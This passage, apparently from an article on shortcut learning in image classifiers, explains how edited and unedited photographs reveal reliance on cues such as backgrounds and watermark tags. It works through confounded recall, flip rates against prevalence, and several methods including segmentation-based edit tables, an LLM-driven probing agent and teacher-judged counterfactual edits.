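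Researchers can also create a shortcut on purpose by sorting photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) takes pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains classifiers on photographs in which each animal appears against only one kind of background. Most of the test photographs reverse the pairing. A classifier that learned to rely on the background will fail on these, but so might one that learned to recognize white ptarmigans and is then shown brown ones. Pasting the same white bird onto both backgrounds would distinguish between these explanations.

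### A tag that seems to matter and does not

A classifier's recall for horses can differ between tagged and untagged photographs even if the tag has no effect. Suppose a classifier ignores tags completely. It finds 90% of the horses at horse shows, where they stand in the open, and 50% of the horses elsewhere. The tags come from an agency that mostly photographs shows:

| Photographs | At shows | Elsewhere | Horses found | Recall |
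|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a tag | 180 | 20 | 162 + 10 = 172 | 86% |
| 800 without a tag | 320 | 480 | 288 + 240 = 528 | 66% |

The tagged photographs have a recall 20 points higher than the untagged ones, and anyone who had read about the horse tag in PASCAL VOC would suspect a shortcut. However, removing the tag from all 200 tagged photographs changes none of the answers, so the true flip rate for such photographs is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

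Comparing the photographs within each setting also gives the right answer. If $r(t, s)$ is the recall for tag status $t$ in setting $s$, and $P(s)$ is the share of all photographs from that setting, the adjusted difference is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\big[r(\text{tag}, s) - r(\text{no tag}, s)\big] = 0.5\,(0.9 - 0.9) + 0.5\,(0.5 - 0.5) = 0$$

In practice the result would be less clear, because only 20 tagged photographs were taken outside shows. The comparison there has a margin of error of about 22 points at 95% confidence, compared with 5 or 6 points at the shows. If the classifier found 12 of those 20 horses instead of 10, there would be no way to tell whether the tag had helped. Strong shortcuts usually present this problem, because the more closely a cue is linked to its usual companions, the fewer photographs there are that show one without the other.

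The adjustment is also possible only if someone thought to record the setting. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise had to consider the pose of the jumping horses to explain the apparent effect of hurdles.

### Where the edit falls short

An edit tests only the cue that someone decided to change. The researchers who removed the horse tag could also have edited meadows, riders and hurdles without ever testing the aeroplane padding.

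An edited picture may also show a scene that rarely occurs. A white ptarmigan on summer grass separates the bird from its usual background, but few photographers will ever take that picture. If the classifier fails on it, the designer learns that the background matters in principle but learns very little about the errors users will see. A placebo edit, such as moving the white bird to another snowfield, shows how much pasting disturbs the classifier. Unlike the test picture, though, it shows a plausible scene, so it doesn't solve this problem. Generated edits raise a further doubt, discussed in the previous section, about whether the generative model changed only what it was supposed to.

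A flip rate also doesn't say how often the cue turns up in use. If a share $q$ of the images in use contain the cue in a misleading combination, and the cue flips a share $F$ of correct answers in such images, the added error is roughly

$$E \approx q \cdot F$$

Suppose a tag flips 70% of answers but appears on one in 1,000 photographs of other objects. It causes 0.7 errors per 1,000 photographs. A background that flips 8% of answers, but conflicts with the object in 30% of photographs, causes 24 errors per 1,000. The tag has the higher flip rate, but the background is the worse shortcut for people who use the classifier. Only unedited photographs from the place of use can show how often a cue conflicts with the object ($q$).

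### Letting photographs suggest the edits

Several methods try to get the benefits of both. Hinns and Martens run a segmentation model over a whole set of photographs. It divides each one into regions with names such as "grass" or "zebra". A program edits one region at a time, by blurring it, shifting its color or filling it with generated content, and notes whether the predicted class changes. The counterfactual frequency table then lists how many flips each name caused:

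$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{region } j \text{ of image } x \text{ has the name } l \text{ and editing it changes the class}\big]$$

The method can find a cue such as grass without anyone suspecting it in advance, but only if the segmentation model has a label for it. Models trained on COCO, a common collection of labeled photographs, have 133 labels, and "watermark" is not among them. The method would have missed the horse tag unless someone had already suspected it and supplied a detector.

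The table is also easy to misread, because regions that appear in more photographs tend to have more flips, or changed predictions. Suppose editing the grass flips the prediction in 90 of 900 photographs, and editing a watermark flips it in 80 of 100. Grass then accounts for 53% of the flips and the watermark for 47%, but the flip rate is 10% for grass and 80% for the watermark. The count is relevant to the total number of errors, and the rate to how strongly the classifier relies on a region, so a table should include both.

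In a first demonstration, Hinns and Martens gave each handwritten digit its own background color. A small network trained on these images reached nearly 100% accuracy on test images with the same colors. They then changed each background to the color of the next digit, and their table lists the background at 100% for all ten digits. This result is impressive if 100% is the share of images whose predicted digit changed. But if it is the share of those changes attributed to the background, it had to be 100%, because they edited only the background.

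They argue that explanations of this kind are always correct, since the edited picture by definition gets a different class. The class does change, but the explanation may be wrong about why. They note that blurring still water changes little while blurring fur can change a lot, so the new class may be due more to the blur than to the animal. A placebo edit of the same region would help here too.

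In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) use a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to guess which cues a classifier relies on. Their program can retrieve the real photographs that score highest for a class, describe what they have in common, and edit or generate images to test a guess. After it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes two sets of image descriptions, one with the suspected cue and one without. An image generator draws them, and the classifier scores the pictures. If the average scores of the two sets don't differ enough, the program starts another round. Most runs ended after two to four rounds. For a detector of teddy bears, the first conclusion was that "educational settings" raised the score, but the generated pictures suggested that the cue was a child playing with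 the bear.

The researchers tested the program on 130 artificial models with 18 types of built-in shortcuts. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for the shortcut cue, and lowers the object's score when the cue is missing. The program did better with repeated checks than without them. Each artificial model follows one clear rule, but a trained network may use eight weak cues at once, so the benchmark is probably easier than analyzing a trained network.

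On real models, the program reported that CLIP recognizes teachers by the classroom and that YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving, uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding is more worrying because people also cross where there is no crosswalk, whereas a classroom may be the best available evidence that the adult in a photograph is a teacher. For both findings, the final check compares two sets of separately generated pictures instead of matched pairs. A generator prompted for a street without a crosswalk may also produce fewer or smaller people, so it would be worth editing the crosswalk out of real photographs before relying on the pedestrian result.

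Bender and colleagues let the classifier under test steer the edit. A generative model changes a real photograph until the classifier gives a different answer, and a person or another model, the teacher, looks at both versions and decides whether the object's true class has changed. If a classifier of hair color stops answering "blond" when the generator has turned a blond woman into a blond man, the hair has not changed, so the classifier must be using gender. The teacher only has to recognize blond hair and needs no theory about the shortcut. The share of edits that do change the true class, which the researchers call feedback accuracy, also serves as a measure of the classifier:

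$$\text{ACC}_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

They then add the failed edits to the training data with the right label and retrain the classifier. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, this was the most consistently effective correction method, though both helped develop it. The method can miss shortcuts, because a cue that the generator cannot draw or remove will not appear among the edits. The feedback accuracy will then be too high.

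### Checking edits against real mistakes

It is not yet clear how well the results of edits predict errors on real photographs. Some of the evidence comes from testing the same cue with both edited and unedited photographs. Unedited photographs overstated the effect of the colored patches next to skin lesions, while for the horse tag both approaches found an effect in the same direction. Neither case shows whether a classifier that is more affected by edits also makes more mistakes in practice.

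One test would be to measure the background gaps of many classifiers on edited pictures and check whether those with the largest gaps also lose the most accuracy on unedited photographs of animals in unusual places. The ptarmigan problem would affect all the classifiers, so their ranking by accuracy loss would be more informative than the size of the losses.

A more direct test starts from the classifier's mistakes. Hinns and Martens mention that their tables can be limited to edits that correct a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 real photographs of animals in unusual places. Moving each animal to its typical background corrects 90 of them, and moving it to another background of the same unusual type corrects 20. The difference suggests that the type of background caused about 70 of the mistakes, or 35%. Finding the net effect of background type would also require making the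 same edits to the photographs that the classifier got right and counting how many of those answers become wrong.
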